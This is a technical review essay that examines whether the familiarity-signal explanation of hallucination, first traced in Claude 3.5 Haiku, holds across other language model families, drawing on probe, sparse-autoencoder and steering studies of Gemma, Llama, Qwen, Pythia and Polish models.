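# How far the entity-recognition explanation of hallucination generalises across language models and kinds of error

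## What is the entity-recognition explanation of hallucination?

A large language model hallucinates when it states something false as fluently as it would state something true, such as a wrong birthplace or the title of a paper that nobody wrote. The entity-recognition explanation is an account of how some of these errors arise. It starts from the observation that a model's internal activity differs between names it has learned about and names it has not. According to the explanation, this difference, or familiarity signal, helps determine whether the model answers a question or replies that it lacks the information, and a hallucination occurs when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact.

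The fullest version of the account is based on work with a single model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

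The reply about Batkin is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues call this "refusal", but they use the same word for declining a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes abstention, which depends on whether the model knows enough, from refusal, which depends on whether it should comply.

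### How a transformer recalls a fact

The models in this literature are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

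In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how a fact travels through this structure in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They gave each model about 1,200 statements that included a subject and a relation but left out the attribute, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should be completed with "Apple". They then blocked parts of the computation and measured how much this impaired the model's predictions.

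Recall began at the last token of the subject's name, where the early layers added information about the subject to that token's vector. Geva and colleagues found that the vector for "Iron Man" most strongly favoured words including "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of the added information came from the early MLPs. Zeroing their output at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers cut the share of such words by about 88% in GPT-2, whereas zeroing attention's output in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

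Meanwhile, the relation ("is owned by") moved to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45%. In somewhat later layers, attention heads at the last token extracted the attribute that matched the relation from the enriched subject vector. Blocking their attention to the subject's tokens lowered the probability by up to 60%. Just before a head extracted it, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy whatever was already prominent. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an attention head specialised in sports. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the part of the head's output that came from Jordan's name favoured the correct sport above every other token.

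With an invented name, the early layers presumably have little to add and the sports head has little to extract, leaving only the general push from the word "sport" towards naming some sport. It therefore makes sense to look for a familiarity signal in the difference between a subject vector that holds a lot of information and one that holds little. Geva and colleagues did not look for one. They kept only statements that the models completed correctly, so their experiments show what happens when recall succeeds, but not when the fact is absent.

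The location of these steps also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern again in the GPT and LLaMA families. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. In one test, cutting these attention layers out of the Qwen-based models' recall changed little, and their contribution showed up only after the team switched to a harsher intervention that zeroes a module's output. In a new model family, a familiarity signal may therefore be in a different layer or component.

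### Features, graphs and probes

To find such a signal, researchers first have to break a model's activity into pieces that a person can interpret, called features. A feature may be active on a particular word, a concept such as Texas, or a situation such as an assistant correcting a user. According to Lindsey and colleagues, single neurons seldom work as features because one neuron typically takes part in many unrelated functions.

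A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers usually then set chosen features to zero and rebuild the activations without them to see what those features contributed, as in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025). A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the cross-layer transcoder used for the Haiku results, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They substitute it for the model's MLPs and then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features were active for one prompt and one output token, and how strongly each feature increased or decreased the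 others and the output.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a name is known. They often grade it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. A good probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test that, researchers use steering. They add a chosen direction to the activations during a run, or amplify or suppress a feature, and observe how the output changes.

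### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku did not abstain on Michael Batkin when Lindsey and colleagues ran it as a plain text predictor, without the formatting that marks a conversation. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball and a short description of the game. They consider this natural for a network that has learned to continue text, since a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport. Later training, known as finetuning, discourages such guesses when the model writes as the Assistant, the character that replies to users. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for the circuitry that holds the guess back, and described the following sequence.

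1. Features that are active in almost any exchange between a human and the Assistant directly activate a group of can't-answer features. These promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". Nothing about the particular question has to set them off, and in this sense they are on by default.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate unknown-name features, which add to the activity of the can't-answer features.
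3. In parallel, sports-related features push towards naming a sport. The can't-answer pathway is stronger, and the model starts its reply with "I", the beginning of the apology, with a probability of 99.7%.
4. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general known-entity and known-answer features. These are active when the Assistant gets a question about people or things it is likely to know about. Both the Jordan features and the general ones inhibit the can't-answer features.
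5. With the can't-answer features nearly silent, "Basketball" receives a probability of 99.9%. It has support from a pathway specific to Jordan and from the general push towards a sport.

The known-entity features resemble ones that Ferrando and colleagues had found earlier in Gemma and Llama models with sparse autoencoders. In Haiku, three groups of features weakened but did not switch off when the question changed. The known-answer group was still at 28% of its Jordan level when the question concerned Batkin. When it concerned Jordan, the can't-answer group fell to 10% of its Batkin level and the unknown-name group to 4%. The label "unknown name" could mislead, because these features fire consistently on last names in general. Lindsey and colleagues chose it because of the features' role in the circuit.

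An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the model itself. They altered each of the three groups of features in both prompts. The multiples below are of each group's highest activation on the unaltered prompts, and a negative multiple pushes the group's activation below zero.

| Question about | Intervention | Most likely start of the reply |
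|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | "I" (start of an apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | can't-answer features at −10× | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | known-answer features at +5× | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | unknown-name features at −20× | chess 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | none | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | can't-answer features at +20× | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
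| Jordan | known-answer features at −20× | openings of words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | unknown-name features at +20× | basketball 99% |

Every intervention on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport without any basis instead of apologising. Chess was the top answer each time, though nothing in the question suggests it, much as pickleball had appeared without the chat formatting. Two of the three interventions on the Jordan prompt also worked in the expected direction, making the model hesitate over a fact it had clearly learned.

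The third did not. Strengthening the unknown-name features left "Basketball" at 99%, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they could not produce an abstention this way before the model's output broke down. The can't-answer features stayed at 8%, so the extra unknown-name activity did not reach them. The known-answer features, which remained fully active, may have suppressed them, or the link from unknown names to abstention may be weaker in the real model than in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, and list the result as an example of a transcoder that may not have learned the model's own mechanism.

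### How far this evidence reaches

The strength of the interventions limits what they can show. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to push features far beyond their ordinary activity to get interesting effects, and take this as a sign that the circuit captures only part of the mechanism. Without intervention, a feature never reaches twenty times its usual maximum or falls well below zero. Changing the answer with such a push shows that the features can affect the output, but it is harder to say how much they do so on an ordinary question.

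The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They describe these as existence proofs and limit their claims to specific examples. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), more broadly presents refusal to answer as the default behaviour "in Claude", although the paper covers only a handful of names and one version of the model.

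The method is also weakest for obscure names. A transcoder can reveal only the computations it has learned features for, and it is less likely to have learned features for rare entities. In such cases, most of the graph consists of error terms that nobody can interpret. A standard graph also leaves out inactive features, but explaining a hallucination requires knowing why the can't-answer features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features only by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, so they had to suspect beforehand that familiarity mattered.

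A more recent paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, gives a reason to doubt the arrangement of the steps as well. In a toy model whose true computation was known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the problem affects the Haiku graph, the direct link from Assistant features to can't-answer features could represent a longer chain with other conditions at the intermediate steps. This objection would weaken the results of interventions on the model itself less than it would weaken the connections shown in the graph.

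### Four claims to test separately

The explanation combines several propositions, and a result in favour of one of them can leave the others untouched. They are as follows:

1. A familiarity signal exists: some internal activity differs between entities the model has knowledge of and entities it does not.
2. The familiarity signal causally affects abstention.
3. Abstention is the default, and familiarity switches it off.
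4. Hallucinations arise when familiarity is present and the fact is not.

Claim 1 is the easiest to replicate. It requires a probe or a set of features that separates known from unknown entities with an AUROC well above 0.5, on names not used to train the probe. The signal need not be in the same layer or the same features as in Haiku. Invented names tend to be made of rarer tokens than famous ones, so a probe could score well by detecting odd spelling. A convincing test would therefore match known and unknown names on length, entity type and token rarity. It would also define "known" by what the model being tested can answer, because fame among humans is only a rough guide to that.

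For claim 2 a researcher has to intervene. Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, gives a small example of why. Two features for the colour green were active on the same token, in similar layers, while the model answered "Green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other did nothing. A gap between information and behaviour also appears on a larger scale. Nguyen and colleagues scored ten models by how much more strongly each leaned towards answering than towards abstaining just before its first word. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. (Many of those questions lacked an answer for reasons other than an unfamiliar name.)

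Replicating claim 2 means showing that raising the signal on unknown entities produces more answers and that lowering it on known entities produces more abstentions. The text should stay coherent, and a random direction of the same size should have much less effect. It also helps to check that the steering acts on familiarity and not on the general tendency to say "I don't know". In a preliminary note in its *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku said it did not know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student, but answered correctly without that instruction. Features for role-playing as a child had raised the "I don't know" features, while the model's knowledge had not changed. Claim 2 is that familiarity affects abstention, which allows for other causes such as this one.

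Claim 3 is hard to establish from replies alone, because a model with a different design would give the same ones. That model would answer by default and abstain only when something signals that a name is unfamiliar, so it would also answer about Jordan and decline to answer about Batkin. Researchers can distinguish the two designs by removing a signal without replacing it. If abstention is the default, setting the familiarity features to zero on a well-known name should make the model abstain, and setting the unknown-name features to zero on an invented name should leave at least some abstention, because the Assistant features still support it. If answering is the default, removing the unfamiliarity signal should be enough to make the model answer.

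The published Haiku interventions do not settle this. Suppressing the unknown-name features abolished the apology about Batkin, as the rival explanation predicts, but the −20× setting pushed those features far below zero, where they can actively inhibit whatever is downstream. The main support for a default is the direct connection in the graph from Assistant features to can't-answer features. A replication would need to find a comparable connection in another model, or show that can't-answer features are already active in conversations that mention no entity. It would also have to use models with conversational finetuning, because Haiku's pickleball answer suggests that a plain text predictor has no such default.

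Evidence for claim 4 has to come from errors that models make without interference. The invented chess career of Michael Batkin shows that a forced familiarity signal can cause a hallucination, but it doesn't show that natural hallucinations have this cause. In the one natural case for Haiku, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write while its known-entity features were weakly active. To replicate the claim, researchers would collect many spontaneous false answers and establish separately that the model lacks each fact, for example by asking in several different wordings. They would then compare the familiarity signal on these questions and on questions where the model abstained. The signal should be higher for the false answers, and lowering it should turn a good number of them into abstentions.

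The number of cases needed to support the explanation depends on how broad the claim is. Lindsey and colleagues say only that at least some hallucinations come from a misfire of the inhibitory circuit, and a few solid cases are enough to support that. For the circuit to explain hallucination in general, most of the false statements models make would have to involve something the model recognises but lacks the relevant fact about. False answers about names the model doesn't recognise would count against this broader claim, as would errors on facts it can recall correctly when asked differently.

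## Do other model families register whether an entity is familiar?

The first claim, that a familiarity signal exists, has support beyond Claude. Researchers have found internal activity that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Pythia models, and in Bielik and PLLuM, two families developed for Polish. This activity may not be a response to familiarity itself, because names that appear often in a model's training data tend to differ in other ways from obscure or invented ones.

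### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. They asked two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to complete statements about each entity, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

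These labels depend on what each model can recall, but Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong. A model can guess a song's genre without recognising the song, or recall a lot about a player but not the facts that Wikidata lists.

The researchers next recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break it into features at each layer. They gave every feature a separation score, which is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every known entity and no unknown one, and a score of 0 means it is active on equal shares of both. For features that mark unknown names, they subtracted the known share from the unknown share instead.

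A feature can score well on one type of entity and be useless on another. Ferrando and colleagues therefore took each feature's lowest score across the four types and selected the feature for which this minimum was highest. The following invented figures show the effect:

| Entity type | Feature A: known − unknown | Score | Feature B: known − unknown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 90% − 10% | 0.80 | 98% − 3% | 0.95 |
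| Films | 70% − 10% | 0.60 | 85% − 10% | 0.75 |
| Cities | 75% − 25% | 0.50 | 80% − 10% | 0.70 |
| Songs | 60% − 15% | 0.45 | 20% − 15% | 0.05 |
| Minimum | | 0.45 | | 0.05 |

Feature B has the higher average, but it barely distinguishes known songs from unknown ones, so the method selects feature A. The researchers also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection.

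In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores for all four entity types rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The highest minimum score followed a similar course, so the features that work across entity types are mostly in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is useful for another reason, since it relies on a separately developed set of autoencoders and is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the Gemma ones. (Steering with these features also changed how often the chat versions declined to answer, which is a matter for claim 2.)

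The selected unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on "20 Angry Men", an altered film title. Both consist of ordinary words, so the feature does more than detect rare spellings. But it was also active on "Michael Joordan", which suggests an odd spelling can be enough to activate it.

Each layer has thousands of features, and some would separate a given set of names by chance. Ferrando and colleagues therefore checked the selected features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

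| Share of new songs on which it was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But the unknown-name feature did not activate on almost half of the songs in both Gemma models, and the known-name feature activated on more than a fifth of them in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for instance as common phrases or as the names of older songs.

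The researchers also checked whether the features merely track how predictable a name's tokens are. On a large sample of web text, no feature's activity had a correlation above 0.067 with the probability the model had given the token. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the feature with the 0.067 correlation, the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, was active on only 0.6% of tokens. Such a rarely active feature will seldom correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. If it were simply on or off, 0.067 would mean that the tokens it marks are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The test gives better evidence that the unknown-name features don't just track predictability. Their correlations lay between zero and 0.047, whereas a detector of unpredictable tokens should have a negative one.

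### Twelve models and 1,440 Polish names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extended the search to twelve instruction-tuned models from four families. Two of the families, Bielik and PLLuM, are adapted to Polish. PLLuM's two larger models, for example, are Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text. The other two, Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, are multilingual without a Polish focus.

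The dataset contains 1,200 real entities and 240 fabricated ones, split evenly among athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each type, Brzezinka selected 30 real entities from each tenth of a popularity ranking based on a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia. The fabricated names follow the rules of Polish word formation, and searches turned up no real entity with the same name. They also match the real names in length so closely that the number of tokens in a name separates the two groups only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.52).

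Each model received a one-sentence question in Polish, equivalent to "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." A probe then read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had looked at the last token of the name. A signal still readable at the end of the prompt is in the right place to influence how the reply begins.

For the largest model in each family, Brzezinka tested the probe on 240 real and 80 fabricated entities that were not in its training data:

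| Model | Probe AUROC | 95% interval | AUROC of first-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.652 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.627 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.407 |

First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. It was a much worse predictor than the probe, so the activations hold information that is barely reflected in the model's uncertainty about how to begin. The contrast is also harder to detect than the one in the same author's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), where probes separated famous entities from fabricated ones almost perfectly in a model with only 1.5B parameters.

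The labels in this dataset record whether an entity exists, not whether the model knows anything about it. When Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 240 real entities, Qwen3-14B got most of its answers right for only seven entities, and PLLuM-12B for 25. By a standard like that of Ferrando and colleagues, nearly all the real names would probably have counted as unknown to Qwen3-14B. The probe for that model was therefore mostly separating real names it could not answer questions about from names of nonexistent entities. Brzezinka raises the possibility that the model retains a trace of a name that appeared in its training data even when it has learned no usable facts about the entity. The probe may instead be picking up something about the names themselves.

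### Odd-looking names as an alternative explanation

An invented name of plausible length can still look wrong because it combines a first name and a surname that seldom occur together, or ends in a way that is unusual for a Polish town. Brzezinka measured how well such clues distinguish invented names from real ones by training classifiers on only the written names, without a language model. The best classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.786. Length and token count reached at most 0.61.

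The probes for the four largest models scored between 0.07 and 0.15 higher than the character classifier. Brzezinka concludes that surface form doesn't explain their performance, but concedes elsewhere that it may still contribute. This caution seems right, because the character classifier learned what Polish names look like only from this dataset, while a language model has read far more of them and could judge their plausibility much better. A probe that detected only how plausible a name looks to the model might also score above the classifier's 0.786. The doubt is greatest for Qwen3 and Gemma-4, where the familiarity score hardly varied with the popularity of real entities. In Bielik and PLLuM the score did rise with popularity, and the oddness of invented names cannot explain a difference among real ones.

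Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that a probe is evidence about a model's internal state only if it beats a classifier given only the question. Kazei's probes predicted whether an answer would be correct, not whether an entity was familiar, and their margin over the best such classifier varied a lot between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 percentage points on two standard question sets, 5.7 and 2.2 times the margins in Qwen3-1.7B. On Kazei's own benchmark, the Qwen3-1.7B probe gained at most about 3 points, which is within the noise.

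Another way to approach the confound is to check the model's training text. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, did this with Pythia, a suite of research models trained only on the Pile, a searchable text collection. They used a language model to replace real subjects with invented ones of similar background, for example replacing the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper with other Australian-sounding names. In samples of both groups, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name at most twice. A probe on the last token of the name separated the groups with an AUROC above 0.9 in models larger than 2B parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers, near where the Gemma and Llama features peaked.

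This confirms that the two groups differ in how often they appear in the model's training data. The probe did worst on people and places, the category in which the most invented names happened to appear in the Pile, as we would expect if the probe tracks exposure. However, Srinivas and colleagues do not report how well spelling alone separates the two groups, and names written by a language model may have a recognisable style.

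Obscure real names are a better control than fabricated ones because they come from the same naming customs as famous names. If a model's activity differs between a little-known Polish footballer and a famous one, the difference is more likely to reflect what the model has read about them. Ferrando and colleagues' main comparison uses real names from Wikidata for both known and unknown entities, so it is stronger evidence of a familiarity signal than the real-versus-fabricated results, although it covers fewer families. Name frequency could still confound the comparison, because obscure entities may come disproportionately from countries whose names are rare in the training text, and fame itself makes the parts of a name more common.

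Names that first appeared after the training cutoff deal with part of this problem. They can belong to people or works that have since become famous, so they need not differ in form from the famous names a model knows. If the names are truly new, researchers also don't have to estimate how often they appeared in the training data. But nearly every post-cutoff question in Kazei's benchmark mentions a year, so a probe could sort the questions by date without registering anything about the entity. *LUMOS* (2026) also cautions that a model may be able to answer some questions about later events from what it learned earlier. The fairest comparison would use distinctive names and ask exactly the same undated question about old and new ones.

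### Similar signals or a shared representation?

A familiarity signal in Gemma could work differently from one in Llama, and Brzezinka makes the same point about the twelve models. The study trained a new probe and chose a new layer for each model, so each probe could use whatever separated the names in that model. Similar scores at similar depths therefore do not show that the models represent familiarity in the same way.

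A stricter test is to train a probe on one model and apply it unchanged to another. *CHORD* (2026) did this in a pilot experiment with three existing hallucination detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose residual streams have the same width. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained for and fell to near chance on the others. This result is weak evidence about what the models have in common, because each model learns its own coordinates. There is no reason to expect the 500th number in Llama's residual stream to correspond to the 500th number in Qwen's.

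In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on one model that can run on another with a different width or number of layers. For multiple-choice trivia, they ran the same 300 example questions, called anchors, through every model. In each model, they joined the residual streams of all layers into one long vector per question, then measured the angle between each new question's vector and each anchor's. The probe's input is therefore always a list of 300 angles, with the anchors in the same order for every model.

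Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but the anchored ones transferred well. Probes that predicted the correct option kept, on average, about 91% of their above-chance AUROC when moved to a new model. A clear exception was Llama-3.2-3B on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Every probe transferred from another model was near chance there, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. A property can therefore be easy to read in two models even if they represent it differently.

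These experiments concerned correct answers, unsafe replies and success at mathematics. They make a shared representation of familiarity plausible but don't test for one. A direct test would train an anchored probe on known and unknown names in Gemma, for example, and apply it to Llama. The informative names would be those familiar to only one of the two models. A probe for familiarity should mark these names as familiar in that model only, while a probe that had just learned to spot odd names would give them similar scores in both.

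*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes detected hallucinations in text by other models nearly as well as in text by the probe's own model. In both cases, the probe read its own model's activations as that model processed the text. The result shows that one model's activations can reveal another model's errors. This would be possible even if the two models had nothing in common internally, so the result does not test whether the other models register an entity as familiar.

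Some evidence also suggests that the underlying mechanism differs between models. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities. Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron and tripling its strength cut the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left its score for Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, compared with 33 to 40 in each of the OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA models. The candidates in those models were also deeper and more widely spread. The strong result for MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B fits poorly with Choe and colleagues' finding that early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in Qwen-based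 models.

Entity cells encode who or what a name refers to, so they aren't themselves a familiarity signal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, features specific to Michael Jordan activate the general known-entity features. If other models also derive familiarity from identity, they probably use different components.

### Mixture-of-experts and 2026 models

Gemma-4, released in 2026, is the newest family in these familiarity studies. Its AUROC of 0.871 suggests that the signal persists in recent open models, though the doubts about name form apply here too. The open models in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters.

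The evidence for mixture-of-experts models is indirect. These models have several alternative MLPs, or experts, in a layer and send each token through only a few of them. This could matter for familiarity, since Geva and colleagues traced much of the early information about a subject to the MLPs. Bakker and Louizos included one mixture-of-experts model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in their transfer tests. Probes trained on other model families to identify the correct trivia option reached an AUROC of 0.944 on it. Probes trained on other families to predict success at mathematics reached only 0.524, while those trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785. The routing between experts may have contributed to this failure, but so may other differences in design and training. Neither result shows whether the model registers that a name is familiar, which would require comparing known and unknown names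 within GPT-OSS-20B.

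## Does changing the familiarity signal change whether other models answer?

Researchers have made Gemma and Llama models abstain more or less often by pushing their activations along a familiarity direction, which supports claim 2. Most of these pushes were much larger than anything the models produce on their own, and smaller ones had weaker and less consistent effects. In one study of Gemma 2 2B, some directions that detected invented entities perfectly had little effect on abstention.

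### Steering with single features

Ferrando and colleagues selected their known-name and unknown-name features in base models, which only continue text. They then tested the same features in the chat versions, which Google and Meta had finetuned to decline some questions the models cannot answer. They asked each model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted a response as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They steered the models by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. In the Gemma models, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

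In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature raised abstention to almost 100% for all four entity types, and the known-name feature lowered it slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce abstention.

Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstentions fell sharply in Gemma 2 2B and also fell in Llama. This is useful evidence because the method doesn't add an overly large steering vector to the activations, although it removes the direction from every layer and token at once.

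Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions, at the lower end of the original strength range. Abstention, as judged by a language model, rose from 33% to 79%, with similar increases for cities, films, players and songs. Under the original phrase-matching rule, the steered rate would have been 92%, so the scoring method probably explains part of the near-total abstention reported earlier.

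The features come from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they affect abstention, which finetuning encourages. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that finetuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The result shows that the feature directions survived finetuning and that abstention is sensitive to them. Finetuning may not have tied abstention to these particular features, though, because a large intervention could also cause abstention through a path the model seldom uses.

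### How an unknown-name signal could block recall

Ferrando and colleagues propose that the unknown-name direction interferes with the attention heads that extract attributes. Two such heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, favour words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one.

An attention head determines how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing that token's key with a query from the current token. The model computes the key from the residual stream, so adding the unknown-name direction at the end of a name changes that name's key. The head then attends less to the name and moves less information about it to the end of the prompt. When Ferrando and colleagues added this direction, attention to the name fell even when the model knew the entity, while steering with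 the known-name feature increased it.

They compared each model's top features with ten random ones at the same layer and strength. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. (The second-best unknown-name feature in that model did so in nine.)

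This route explains why the model might fail to retrieve an attribute, but not why it abstains. Claude 3.5 Haiku, run as a plain text predictor, had no facts about Michael Batkin to retrieve and named a sport anyway, so something else has to promote abstention. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention on statements the model had to complete, but measured abstention on questions, so they did not test whether the change in attention causes abstention. One could test this by blocking the extraction heads from attending to a known name and checking whether the chat model then abstains.

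Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, ran a broader version of that test on the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They switched off all attention from layer 17 onwards, including both heads. The model then declined to answer 75% of questions about a small set of invented entities, up from 60%, which fits the proposed route. But it still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly, so the late heads cannot be essential for recalling easy facts.

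### A dose-response experiment in Gemma-4-12B

Of the largest models in the four families Brzezinka tested, only Gemma-4-12B ever abstained. Brzezinka used three groups of 42 athletes: well known, real but obscure, and invented. The familiarity direction was the average activation for the well-known group minus the average for the other two, measured in layer 30 at the last token of the prompt. Brzezinka then added this direction at 13 strengths, positive and negative, while the model answered.

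| Athletes (42 each) | Abstention without steering | Pushed towards "familiar" (+8) | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" (−24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | no figure given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | no figure given |

Abstention fell from 73% to zero for the obscure and invented athletes together, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Abstention on the well-known athletes rose steadily as the push towards "unfamiliar" grew. Brzezinka reports that this push also raised abstention to its ceiling in the other two groups, but gives no exact figures. The strengths are multiples of the typical size of one entry in the residual stream vector, which has 3,840 entries. A strength of 24 is therefore 24/√3840, or about 39% of the vector's length, and a strength of 8 is about 13%. These pushes are much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues,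 although Brzezinka applied them at every position instead of at a few tokens.

Three random directions of the same length never produced an abstention. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every randomly steered answer was empty, repetitive, not in Polish or a jumble of tokens. No answer steered along the familiarity direction had any of these faults, so the size of the steering change cannot explain the result. But random directions that destroy the text are a coarse control, as Brzezinka acknowledges, because another meaningful direction might also produce fluent abstentions.

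With 42 athletes per group, the unsteered rate of 24% has a 95% interval of 14 to 39%. Brzezinka also built and tested the direction on the same athletes, which may have inflated the effect. The direction could reflect fame or the form of the names as well as familiarity.

Brzezinka's main caveat is that the steering continued throughout the answer, so it shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that the model's own assessment of the name normally does so. Showing that would require either interventions on new entities, applied only at the end of the prompt, or evidence that an upstream change in familiarity acts through this direction.

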